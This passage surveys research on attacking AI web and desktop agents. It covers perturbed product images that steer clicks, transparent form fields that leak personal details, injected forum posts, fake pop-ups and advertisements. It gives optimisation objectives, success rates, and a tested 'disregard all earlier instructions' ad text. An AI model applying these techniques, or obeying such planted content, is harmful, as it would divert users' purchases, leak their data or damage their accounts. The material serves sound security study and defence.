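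The researchers also tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. They took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch", replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch altered to resemble an Apple Watch, and asked for a recommendation. Atlas chose the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than the others. The altered picture worked despite sharing the page with other products, so dilution doesn't always prevent the attack. But this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate, and Atlas only gave advice about a screenshot and didn't buy anything.

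The researchers chose their source and target pictures by hand for these cases, and most of the questions concerned one or two pictures that filled the model's view. Both conditions favour the attacker. But a real attacker could try many versions on the commercial model and publish only one that worked, so Zhang and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. The perturbations are barely noticeable in some pictures, though an attentive viewer would spot them in others.

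### Images that carry instructions

Images meant to make a model comply with a request transfer much less reliably. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images built to make open vision-language models answer harmful requests. The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time, and no image worked on any model except the one it was built on, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. They then built images on groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke every model in its group but none outside it, and searching longer did not change this.

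Using several models had more than doubled the success of the CLIP attack, so it is puzzling that it did nothing here. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure by separating changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation of that input. They start with a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and multiplies it by weights $w$:

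$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Another network can store the same information in a different arrangement, $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, with compensating weights $\tilde w = Q^{T}w$. The two networks give identical answers to every input, so any change to $x$ affects both equally. But a change $\delta$ made directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which can be quite different.

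If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack pushes the other network in the wrong direction half the time, and its effect is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the original size. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how often real attacks will fail.

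Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. The language model normally takes text as input, but a picture reaches it as a set of numbers placed directly into its internal workings. Gupta and colleagues compared several such models just after the projector and found no two that represented pictures in a similar way. When they left out the image side and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, the resulting jailbreaks did transfer. Text jailbreaks also transferred, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

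Zhang and colleagues found that some altered photographs do transfer, although this account, taken literally, predicts that none should. The projector's job may explain the discrepancy. Every developer trains a projector to pass on what is in the picture, so if a perturbation makes the encoder register a red blanket, each model's projector can translate "red" into the form its own language model uses. But an order hidden in a picture depends on a precise pattern of numbers reaching the language model, and a different projector will scramble that pattern. The two studies suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

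When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and moved it towards a short text about a well-known person smoking, the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and legible pieces of the words. This may also help explain why attacks transfer, since other models can recognise a faint picture of the target even if they share no parameters with the models used to make it.

### Forcing an exact click

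Han and colleagues measured how well an image attack on web agents transfers between models. Their attack, WebMirage, optimises a product picture so that the policy model writes the exact command to click the attacker's item. They optimised each picture on one open model, then tested it unchanged on others.

| Built on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
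| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| LLaVA v1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA v1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| LLaVA v1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA v1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA v1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA v1.5 | 4.5% |

The top six rows pair close relatives, such as successive versions of a model or variants that largely share an image encoder. The bottom four pair models of different designs. An agent developer who only adjusts a public model therefore gains little from keeping the new parameters secret, since an attacker can develop the attack image using the public original. The bottom four rows are probably the better guide to closed commercial models, none of which were tested.

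The image had some effect even when it didn't change the click. Han and colleagues measured how likely each model was to write the attacker's command, using the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the command becomes more likely. For the pair of models with the lowest success rate, it fell from 1.287 to 0.880. If this is an average over the command's tokens, the typical probability of each token rose from about 28% to 41%. For closely related models, that probability reached about 89% in the best case. The perturbation made every model more likely to choose the attacker's item, but the browser can click only one thing, so the attack succeeds only if that item becomes the model's first choice.

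### Misperception doesn't always transfer

Attacks that make a model misperceive an image, like those that give it commands, can fail to transfer to other models. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which screen users' requests before the main model sees them. They altered harmless photographs to make the guard model label them unsafe, by making their embeddings resemble those of violent or sexual pictures. This worked for 75.6% to 85.9% of the images on the guard model they had attacked, but for only 0.7% to 3.7% on the other three.

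This attack changes what the model perceives, yet it transfers even less well than the forced clicks. Shi and colleagues cite the different image encoders in the four guard models as a reason. They built each picture on a single encoder, and the CLIP attack also did badly under that condition. The search also rewarded the specific answer "unsafe", which ties the picture more closely to one model. They didn't want the attack to transfer, because the attacker in their scenario is a competitor who wants to disrupt a rival's service without triggering the competitor's own guard model.

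So a transferable picture seems to need both a target that other models can recognise and a search across several models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) combines the two in an attack on shopping agents. A user asks for the cheapest item on a screen that shows an expensive product and a cheap one. The attacker perturbs the picture of the expensive product by up to 8/255, both to make the model output that product's screen coordinates and to move the picture's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 low-cost items.

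Images built on one open model made GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the expensive product in 9% to 13% of 200 scenarios. Images built on two open models raised this to 35% to 41%, compared with 2% without an attack. These rates are high for an attack that partly targets an exact output. But the attacker needed to know the screen layout, each run involved only one decision, and all three closed models date from 2024. On an open agent, targeting only the coordinates succeeded in 45% of scenarios, targeting only the cheap appearance in 39%, and targeting both in 82%. These results don't establish which target carried over to the closed models.

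### Why readable text protects a picture

Zhang and colleagues saw the same protective effect of text that Wu and colleagues had measured in their artificial test. They took a screenshot of a news article and perturbed only its photograph, to make models mistake the person pictured for somebody else. The attack failed on every model, but it worked on some of them when the perturbation covered the entire screenshot, including the words. Even then, asking what the article said led the model to read the headline and find the right name.

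Medicine boxes with large printed names were also difficult to attack, and the researchers had to raise the cap on pixel changes to 32/255, four times their usual limit. At that strength, five of the six models repeatedly described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised the drug and gave a warning.

The likely reason is that vision-language models have become very good at reading. An attack on CLIP mainly changes a picture's overall impression, but the model can weigh that impression against any words printed in the picture. Many web agents are also protected by the accessibility tree, which provides a product's name and price as text, so changing a photograph's pixels cannot alter them.

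Text doesn't always override the image. Qian and Kang designed the "cheap appearance" part of their attack because agents kept reading the price. In the successful attacks they examined by hand, 45% of the agents' explanations acknowledged the high price but justified the choice anyway, for example by calling the item a basic model or better value. These explanations may not reflect what drove the decision. Still, a high price doesn't strictly contradict a cheap appearance, so the model can explain the conflict away. A headline that names one person makes it harder to justify identifying someone else.

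Text also protects only the facts it states. If a listing is titled "grey wool blanket", the agent has a reason to doubt a picture that looks red, but if the title is just "wool blanket", the agent can judge the colour only from the photograph. The seller writes the title and can leave the colour out.

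## Does fooling the model also change what the browser does?

Fooling the model often doesn't change what the browser does. The scaffold processes the model's reply before anything happens on the page, and it may discard the part the attacker corrupted or match it to someone else's product. When Han and colleagues counted only clicks the browser made, the best earlier attack succeeded in 17.4% of runs on average. Their attack, WebMirage, which they designed to account for the steps after the model's reply, succeeded in 91.9%.

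### What stands between a reply and a click

The numbers on a page's elements change when the shop reorders its results. If a seller's altered photograph makes the model write "21", but the seller's blanket is element 14 by the time a shopper's agent arrives, the agent clicks on another seller's blanket.

The shop also decides which products appear beside the seller's. An agent that picks the seller's product over four unremarkable ones because of an altered photograph may still choose a fifth that fits the request better.

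An attack can fail even when the model's reply favours the attacker's item, because the scaffold discards the explanation. In the web agent SeeAct, the scaffold keeps only a letter for the chosen element, the name of an action and any text to type. If the perturbation changes the reasoning but not the letter, the browser clicks the same element it would have clicked without the attack.

The last obstacle is in preparing the image. To use projected gradient descent, the attacker must calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change the model's reply. But software between the page and the model converts colours, resizes the screenshot and sometimes draws boxes on it. These programs usually provide no gradients, so the attacker has to imitate them or work around them.

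*MIRAGE* (2026), a study of visual prompt injection, accounts for this gap by scoring two stages separately. The first rate covers the action the model proposes. The second counts a success only if the agent then names the exact action and element, such as a click on the purchase button.

### Perturbing the whole page

In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these obstacles by assuming the attacker controls the entire page and knows the model's parameters. Since the attacker controls the layout, the target can be a click at fixed screen coordinates. The main remaining problem is the step from the page to the screenshot.

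In their account, a screenshot records the page's colours after the computer has converted them for its monitor. Each type of monitor has its own colour profile, so the same page produces slightly different pixel values on different monitors. The first version of the study, *EnvInjection* (2025), tested an attack that ignores this conversion. The researchers calculated perturbations on screenshots, as earlier attacks had done, and added them to the page itself. The success rate was zero on all five open models.

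They solved the problem by training a neural network to imitate the colour conversion. For training data, they applied random perturbations to pages and recorded the pixel values before and after conversion, which gave 16,240 pairs. They also replaced the resizing software with a version that provides gradients. This let them trace how each pixel on the page affected the model's reply.

With a cap of 16/255, the attack then succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. It also worked when users phrased their requests differently. On one set of pages, rewording lowered the success rate only from 98.8% to 95.7%. The researchers counted a success when the model wrote the exact click command the attacker wanted, so they did not measure whether the browser carried it out. This matters less here than in a shop, because the attacker knows what is at the chosen coordinates.

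Some attacks that ignore colour conversion probably still work. Han and colleagues simulated only how the screenshot is resized and divided into patches for the model, and their altered pictures still worked after a browser displayed them. The zero result in the earlier test may depend on how an agent takes its screenshots.

### Images on a desktop

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attack desktop agents with a "malicious image patch", an altered image covering about a seventh of the screen. The patch can be part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post, and the agent receives it whenever it takes a screenshot. They tested the attack in Windows Agent Arena, a collection of Windows tasks, with Llama 3.2 Vision as the policy model.

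These agents include a screen parser, a separate program that finds the buttons, text and pictures in a screenshot and draws numbered boxes around them. The parser provides no gradients, so the researchers ran it first and optimised the patch on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn. They put the patch in an area without boxes and checked regularly that the perturbation hadn't caused the parser to draw new ones there. They rounded the pixel values after every step because an image file can't store fractions of a colour level.

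The agents act by writing short programs, which the scaffold runs, so the target reply was a complete program. One 33-token program filled the computer's memory, and another of 52 tokens opened a pornographic website. Neither goal depends on which number the parser gives to an icon, but the model has to reproduce the entire program exactly.

A patch optimised for one request on one screen always worked for that combination, but never worked on new screens. With new requests on the same screen, it worked in 31% to 100% of cases, depending on the program, the setting and how randomly the model chose its words.

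The researchers then optimised patches across 12 requests and 12 screens at once. This took up to 20,000 steps for the desktop background and up to 28,000 for the social media post, compared with up to 600 and 3,000 for a single request and screen. On new requests and new screens, these patches always worked when the model used no randomness, and worked in 75% to 90% of cases at the most random setting. When the agent used a different screen parser, they still worked in 40% to 98% of cases without randomness.

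An agent may not see the patch until it is partway through a task, when its input includes a record of earlier steps. To test this, an agent was started from an empty desktop and had to navigate to a social media site on its own. On new screens, the two programs then appeared in 67% and 42% of cases, again without randomness.

However, the patch always appeared in a predictable place, either at the centre of the background or in the first post of the feed, while icons and other posts changed around it. A seller in an online shop can't count on such predictable placement.

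### Pages that keep changing

In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the malicious image has a fixed position. Their attacker is an ordinary user who uploads one image and can't predict where it will appear or what will surround it. Their attack, Chameleon, optimises the image over many simulated pages.

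For these pages, GPT-4o turned each of six real websites, including Amazon and the music service NetEase Cloud Music, into an empty template with the same design. Each simulated page was made by filling a template with a random selection of items, such as product pictures with titles and prices, from a collection that averaged more than 5,000 items per site. Another model wrote a plausible user request for each page.

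Chameleon also uses the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The attacker minimises

$$L = L_{\text{reply}} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{in}}}$$

where $L_{\text{reply}}$ falls as the target reply becomes more likely, $\bar{A}_{\text{in}}$ is the average attention on the attacker's image and $\bar{A}_{\text{out}}$ is the average attention on the rest of the screenshot. The second term falls when the model concentrates on the image, which makes changes elsewhere on the page less of a distraction.

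Chameleon's average success rate ranged from 16.6% on Qwen2-VL to 50.1% on LLaVA-1.5. The researchers also reimplemented two older approaches, which had success rates of only 4% to 11%. One was the malicious image patch, trained on 12 handmade screenshots per image. It had done far better in tests by Aichberger and colleagues, where the patch stayed in the same position.

The simulated pages contributed more to success than the attention term did. Replacing them with 100 manually collected screenshots lowered success by about 16 points on both models tested, while removing the attention term lowered it by 4.6 points on one model and 7.5 on the other.

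These rates are for an unusually large cap of 32/255. They again describe the model's reply, which had to exactly match a command to open a particular web address. The researchers also ran one full demonstration, in which an agent controlling a browser on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music opened the attacker's site instead of a playlist.

A fixed web address is a convenient target because the model has to write the same command wherever the image appears. But a seller who wants the agent to click a particular product needs the model to write a different label on each page.

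### How WebMirage aims at the click

WebMirage first finds interchangeable places on a page, such as the cells of a product grid, which Han and colleagues call "role slots". These slots hold the same kind of item at roughly the same size, so the attacker's picture could appear in any of them.

At each optimisation step, the software creates a new version of the page with the attacker's picture in a randomly chosen slot and pictures of similar products in the other slots. The rest of the page stays the same.

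Next, it rebuilds the list of labels that the scaffold would produce for this version. If the attacker's blanket is now element 14, the target reply contains 14, and if the blanket is element 9 in the next version, the target changes to 9. The picture therefore has to make the model choose the blanket and read off its current label, because repeating one number would fail when the label changes.

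Finally, WebMirage ignores the parts of the model's reply that the scaffold discards. Han and colleagues identify the parts it keeps through dataflow analysis, which traces values through a program's code without running it. They follow the reply from where it enters the agent's code to where the browser acts, and record which parts get that far.

The attacker then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

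$$\mathbb{E}_{k,\,z}\left[-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\log P\big(y_k^{\,j} \mid y_k^{<j},\; I(x+\delta,\,k,\,z),\; q_k\big)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the slot that holds the attacker's picture $x$, $z$ denotes the rival pictures, and $I$ is the resulting screenshot. The input $q_k$ contains the user's request and the rebuilt labels, and $y_k$ is the reply that names the attacker's item under those labels. The set $A$ contains the positions in the reply that determine the command, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the slots and rival pictures that the software samples.

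Restricting the sum to $A$ shortens the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average. This raises a one-token label's share of what the attacker is optimising from about 1% to about 10%. With the 88-token target, most of the optimisation goes into reproducing an explanation that nobody will use.

### Clicks in the browser

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks: 1,710 on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart, Airbnb and the childcare site Care.com, and 540 in the VisualWebArena shop. On the public sites, the researchers' own browser replaced one picture locally, so no altered image reached a real platform. The agents on these sites were SeeAct and WebVoyager, each tested with five open models. The VisualWebArena agents used CogVLM.

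Every image attack had the same 16/255 cap. A run counted as a success only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

| Agent | Attack of Wu and colleagues | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, set-of-marks | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

A low success rate for an old attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent is robust. In the third row, attack success ranges from 8.9% to 96.2% even though the agent, the tasks and the cap are the same. A developer who had tried only the captioner attack would have thought this agent fairly safe. It might be safe from a seller who knows only the captioner, since WebMirage also requires the policy model's parameters.

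The table also shows that an attacker can corrupt the model's reply without controlling the browser. SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so Han and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to make the model's explanation name the attacker's item as the best match. The browser clicked that item in only about 15% of runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chameleon. Han and colleagues had to change its goal to a click on one fixed label and halve its original cap. On LLaVA-1.5, Chameleon reached 37% on Amazon and 43% on the Chinese shopping site Taobao in its original tests, but 17.8% on the retail sites in this comparison.

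Another test suggests why WebMirage did so much better than Chameleon. When Han and colleagues made WebMirage optimise the full reply, as Chameleon does, its average success rate fell from 91.9% to 70.4%. The optimisation also did not converge within 1,500 rounds, compared with an average of 441 for the shorter target. But 70.4% is still four times Chameleon's rate, so most of WebMirage's advantage must come from something other than the shorter target. The rebuilt labels are the most obvious candidate.

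When the item altered by WebMirage was visible but irrelevant to the user's request, the agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. This makes the attack harder to notice, but it also suggests that the altered picture mostly affects choices between similar items and can't make an agent buy a blanket when the user wants a lamp.

### New pages and complete purchases

The rates in the table are for new user requests, but on page arrangements that WebMirage had used during optimisation. Han and colleagues therefore also tested arrangements in which the picture had moved or appeared with different competing items. The next table gives averages over the five models in SeeAct.

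| Type of site | WebMirage, familiar arrangement | WebMirage, new arrangement | Chameleon, new arrangement | WebMirage, whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 5.9% | 91.4% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 90.6% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 8.2% | 87.8% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 3.2% | 70.5% |

WebMirage lost only a few points on new arrangements. A stricter test used 420 retail tasks with four suitable products each. Success was 97.4% when one competing product was new and 91.4% when all three were. Moving the altered picture had a larger effect, lowering success from 96.8% to 85.6% after three shifts. When the competing products and the picture's position both changed, success was 80.0%.

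The last column counts only runs in which the agent then completed the purchase or booking, or chose the attacker's service provider. Across all four types of site, this happened in 86.9% of runs, compared with 90.0% for the click alone. Han and colleagues examined the 265 runs that failed after the click. Login requirements stopped 43% of them, pop-ups 32% and network problems 15%. The agent strayed from the task without an external cause in only 9%, so agents seldom reconsider once they have picked the wrong item.

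The size of the perturbation matters more than the arrangement of the page. On the retail tasks, the average success rate was 73.2% when the perturbation was capped at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. The attack also worked better with larger pictures. It succeeded in 97.4% of runs when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot, but in only 62.8% when it filled 2%, even though the researchers optimised the attack separately for each size.

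This helps explain the lower rates for home services, where listings have small photographs. Requests in that category also tend to depend on written facts, such as a babysitter's experience, which a photograph can't easily convey.

### How far the WebMirage results reach

The 91.9% figure is a worst case in which the attacker has the agent's code and the model's parameters while preparing the image. That assumption is realistic for the many people who run open agents on open models, but it doesn't hold for commercial agents built on closed models. In the transfer tests, the same images succeeded in less than a quarter of runs on models of a different design.

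The models were also small, with no more than 34 billion parameters, and mostly dated from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model might compare the items more carefully before choosing, although these tests don't show that it would.

Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack and in which it had chosen a different item from the attacker's, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. The success rate therefore covers only tasks the agent can do, and leaves out the many ways a weak agent can fail before an attacker's image makes any difference.

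Swapping the picture inside the browser also bypassed any processing a real shop applies to uploaded photographs. Han and colleagues tested compression alone as a defence, and it lowered the attack's average success rate to 75.2%.

Finally, the study covers only agents that choose from a list of labelled elements and leaves out those that give screen coordinates.

### Agents that answer with coordinates

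*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar gap between reply and action in models that write coordinates. Such a model writes each coordinate one digit at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 across the screen. If it writes 743 instead of 742, the click will probably still hit the same button, but if it writes 842, the click lands a tenth of the screen away. An attack that treats the reply as ordinary text weights both errors equally.

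To move the click to a chosen place, Ran and Zhao minimise

$$L = -\frac{\sum_i a_i \log p_i(d_i)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the digit the attacker wants at position $i$, $p_i(d_i)$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $a_i$ is 100, 10 or 1 according to the digit's place. The search therefore concentrates on the hundreds, where a mistake would move the click furthest.

They tested this on OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models that specialise in finding elements on a screen. When they optimised the whole reply as text, the click landed on the chosen element in 13.1% of cases on OS-Atlas and 15.6% on UGround. Optimising only the digits, with equal weights, raised this to 35.2% and 50.7%, and using unequal weights raised it to 44.9% and 62.7%. As with WebMirage, the attack worked better when the optimisation target matched what the software would do with the reply.

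A seller couldn't use this attack as it stands, because Ran and Zhao altered the entire screenshot directly. They also calculated the clicks from the model's coordinates instead of running a browser.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, come closer to the seller's position. Their attacker controls one product picture, with a cap of 8/255, and doesn't know which of five places in the grid it will occupy or which products will surround it. The coordinates of the right click depend on that place, so there is no fixed reply to aim for. Instead, they maximise the attention on the attacker's picture as a share of the attention on the whole screenshot:

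$$\log \frac{\Psi(P)}{\Psi(V)}$$

Here $\Psi(P)$ is the total attention on the picture and $\Psi(V)$ is the total on the screenshot. The attack averages this over all five places, many sets of rival products, and the parts of the model that respond most to images. Unlike Chameleon, which uses attention to support a fixed target reply, this attack uses attention alone and lets the agent work out the coordinates.

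In a mock shop, agents started from a blank browser page and navigated to the products. They chose the attacker's product in 83.7% of runs. Without the perturbation, they chose it in 20%, the rate expected by chance with five products. The study's open models included Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, all much newer than those in the WebMirage tests, so the weakness isn't limited to models from 2023 and 2024.

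The attention attack had the largest advantage over an attack on the model's written reasoning when the agent wrote little. When Qwen3-VL explained its choice, the attention attack succeeded in 93.3% of runs, compared with about 60% for the attack on written reasoning. When it gave only an action, the rates were 80.8% and 32.5%. The attention attack still requires the model's parameters, though an image built on a public model also worked on versions that other developers had fine-tuned.

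## How often do injected text, pop-ups and fake interface elements succeed?

Published success rates for injected text, pop-ups and fake interface elements range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from what each study counts as a success and how much of the screen the attacker controls. In many tests, agents click a misleading pop-up or advertisement most of the time. Results vary more for longer malicious tasks, with agents finishing at most 17% of them in one benchmark and some agents finishing nearly all of them in another.

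In these attacks, the attacker only writes text or draws a button. This doesn't require gradients or a public copy of the model, so keeping a commercial model's parameters secret doesn't prevent the attacks.

### Hidden fields in web forms

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can change a website's code, such as a dishonest developer or someone who has tampered with a software library the site uses.

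The attack adds a copy of a real form field, such as the box for a recipient's name. The copy is completely transparent, so a person sees at most some extra white space. Its label, which agents can read in the page's code, falsely marks it as the right place to enter the name. After the agent types the name and pauses for a second, a script sends the name to the attacker and deletes the copied field. The agent then continues the user's task.

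One test of the SeeAct agent used 177 single steps from saved versions of real websites, each involving a personal detail. With GPT-4V as the policy model, the agent leaked the detail in 70% of steps when a fake copy of a form field stood directly above the genuine one. The rate fell to 4% when the copy was at the very bottom of the page, and averaged 38% over eight positions. The smallest open model leaked details in at most 16% of steps, but it also got only 10% of steps right without an attack, compared with 78% for GPT-4V.

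Liao and colleagues also tried to make the agent type out the user's entire request. This never worked while the field was transparent, because SeeAct decides what to do from the screenshot alone and only then reads the page's code to find the right element. By the time it read the hidden instruction, it had already decided to type a name. When the researchers made the instruction faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V typed the full request in up to 16% of steps, but the two open models still never did.

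The 70% figure is an imperfect measure of the risk that agents add. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) point out in *WASP* that someone who controls the form fields on a checkout page can collect what visitors type without deceiving an agent. Liao and colleagues accept that traditional attacks can steal individual details this way. But the user gives the full request to the agent and never types it into the page, so a traditional script can't capture it. The 16% figure, though much lower, is therefore a better measure of the added risk.

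### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

The WASP benchmark runs on private copies of a discussion forum and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker has only an ordinary user's account, so they can write a post or comment, or report a problem with somebody's code, but can't create pop-ups or change the layout.

Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project, making the attacker a co-owner of it, and changing the email address on the user's account. These are more serious than the mistaken purchases and unwanted votes in Wu and colleagues' text attack. Evtimov's group paired each goal with two easy user requests, such as commenting on a post, and delivered each attack in two ways, for a total of 84 test cases.

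One delivery method is a plain written instruction to visit another page and do something there. It works only if the agent remembers the instruction after leaving the attacker's post. The VisualWebArena scaffold keeps no such memory and shows the model only the current page, the page's address and the user's request. For agents of this kind, the researchers hid the instruction in a link's address, in a part that the web server ignores. When the agent follows the link, the model sees the instruction in the new page's address.

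The benchmark measures whether an agent starts on the attacker's goal and whether it completes that goal. For the first measure, GPT-4o classifies whether the attack diverted the agent, based on a record of its reasoning and actions. For the second, a script checks the final state of the website. The table gives results for agents whose prompts had no added warning.

| Agent | Started attacker's goal | Completed attacker's goal | Completed user's task under attack |
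|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, page text through tools | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, set-of-marks | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, page text through tools | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across all the agents tested, including those given a warning, between about 17% and 86% of attacks got the agent to start following the injected instructions, but only 0% to 17% got it to complete the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence" in the NeurIPS version of their paper.

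Weak ability can look like security because completing an attack takes two things:

$$P(\text{complete}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{start})$$

For an attack to succeed, the agent has to accept the attacker's instruction and then carry out several steps without a mistake. Only a low rate of acceptance shows that the agent resists attacks. The o1 agent started following the instruction in 72 of the 84 cases and completed the attacker's goal in 14, or about 19% of the cases it started. An agent that started equally often but finished 80% of those cases would complete the attacker's goal in about 69% of all cases.

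The researchers traced GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on something irrelevant, even though its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.

Agents' difficulty with long tasks hardly affects the user's tasks in WASP, because they were chosen to be short. The o1 agent completed about 70% of them under attack, but only 21% of ordinary, longer tasks on the same two sites. An agent can therefore seem both useful and secure in the same test even if it is too unreliable to complete harder tasks for either the user or the attacker. Web agents have since become much better at long tasks, so developers can no longer rely on them to fail at an attacker's harder tasks.

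The o1 and GPT-4o mini agents in the table received the page's text as tool output so that their instruction-hierarchy training would apply to it. Both agents still started on the attacker's goal in more than half of cases, though the training may help in other settings.

The main results also assume that the attacker knows the user's request and can present the malicious step as part of it. This assumption is easier to meet on a forum, where an attacker can guess that many visitors will want to vote or comment.

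### Pop-ups that mention the user's task

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) designed an attack that relies heavily on knowing the user's request. They drew pop-ups on the screens of agents working on 50 OSWorld tasks and 72 VisualWebArena tasks. Each pop-up had a headline summarising the user's request, an instruction to click an exact location, and a fake confirmation button. The researchers also put the headline and instruction in the accessibility tree for agents that read it.

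On average, five models from 2024 clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. Rates ranged from 62% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena to 100% for an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from OSWorld screenshots. The researchers ignored each click and drew the pop-up again at the next step if there was room. In OSWorld, most attacked runs reached the 15-step limit, and no agent completed more than 10% of the user's tasks.

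Zhang and colleagues then varied the headline, using GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

| Content of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot | OSWorld, set-of-marks | VisualWebArena, set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's actual request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request from the screen's content | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
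| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so the attack depends on the text. Attackers who have to guess the user's request succeed much less often, especially on VisualWebArena. The 86% average is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for an advertiser who doesn't know why a visitor came to the page.

The pop-up's instruction also affected how often agents clicked. When it told the screenshot-only agent to click on the pop-up without giving coordinates, the click rate on OSWorld fell from 93% to 11%. GPT-4 Turbo was poor at working out coordinates. The set-of-marks agent, which could read a numbered label on the pop-up, still clicked in 73% of steps. As in WASP, some of the apparent resistance was an inability to act, which newer agents that locate buttons accurately won't share.

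Measuring success per step can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In one test, the researchers reminded the agent at every step to ignore pop-ups, then slightly reworded the pop-up. The agent clicked in 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. One click can be enough to open a malicious site. If the agent had an independent 10.4% chance of clicking at each step, it would click at least once in about 81% of 15-step runs. The observed 44% is lower because the clicks were concentrated in some tasks or because many runs had fewer steps with a pop-up.

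An agent's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the attack. In one example on an airline's website, the agent correctly said it needed to click the departure city field, but then gave the coordinates from the pop-up. Software that checks only the explanation would have missed the attack.

### Advertisements that anyone could buy

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only buy an advertisement. The attacker doesn't know the agent, the model or the user's request, and the advertisement can contain only text, images and links. Its text says that it is covering content the agent needs, and it includes a button that appears to close the advertisement but is actually its link.

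On the same 72 VisualWebArena tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o clicked the advertisement in 73% of tasks when it read only the accessibility tree and in 94% when it also saw the screenshot. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 38% and 67%. The open model UI-TARS-1.5 clicked in 22% to 24% of tasks on OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues also placed other texts in the same advertising space, which provides the most direct comparison available between different kinds of misleading messages.

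| Text of the advertisement | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advertisement | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Demand to disregard all earlier instructions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Guess at the user's request | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Fake virus alert | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Claim to be blocking the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

Both models ignored a crude attempt to override their instructions, but mostly followed a message that presented the click as a way to continue. A competent web agent often has to close overlays, so it can follow such a message without abandoning the user's task. Training a model to reject orders that conflict with the user's request may therefore not help much here, because the click appears to be part of completing that request.

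With GPT-4o and set-of-marks, a pop-up advertisement covering 4% of the screen succeeded in 38% of tasks, and one covering 8% succeeded in 94%. Enlarging it to 12% brought almost no further gain. Banners and sidebars worked in about 80% of tasks, so the attack doesn't require an overlay that interrupts the page.

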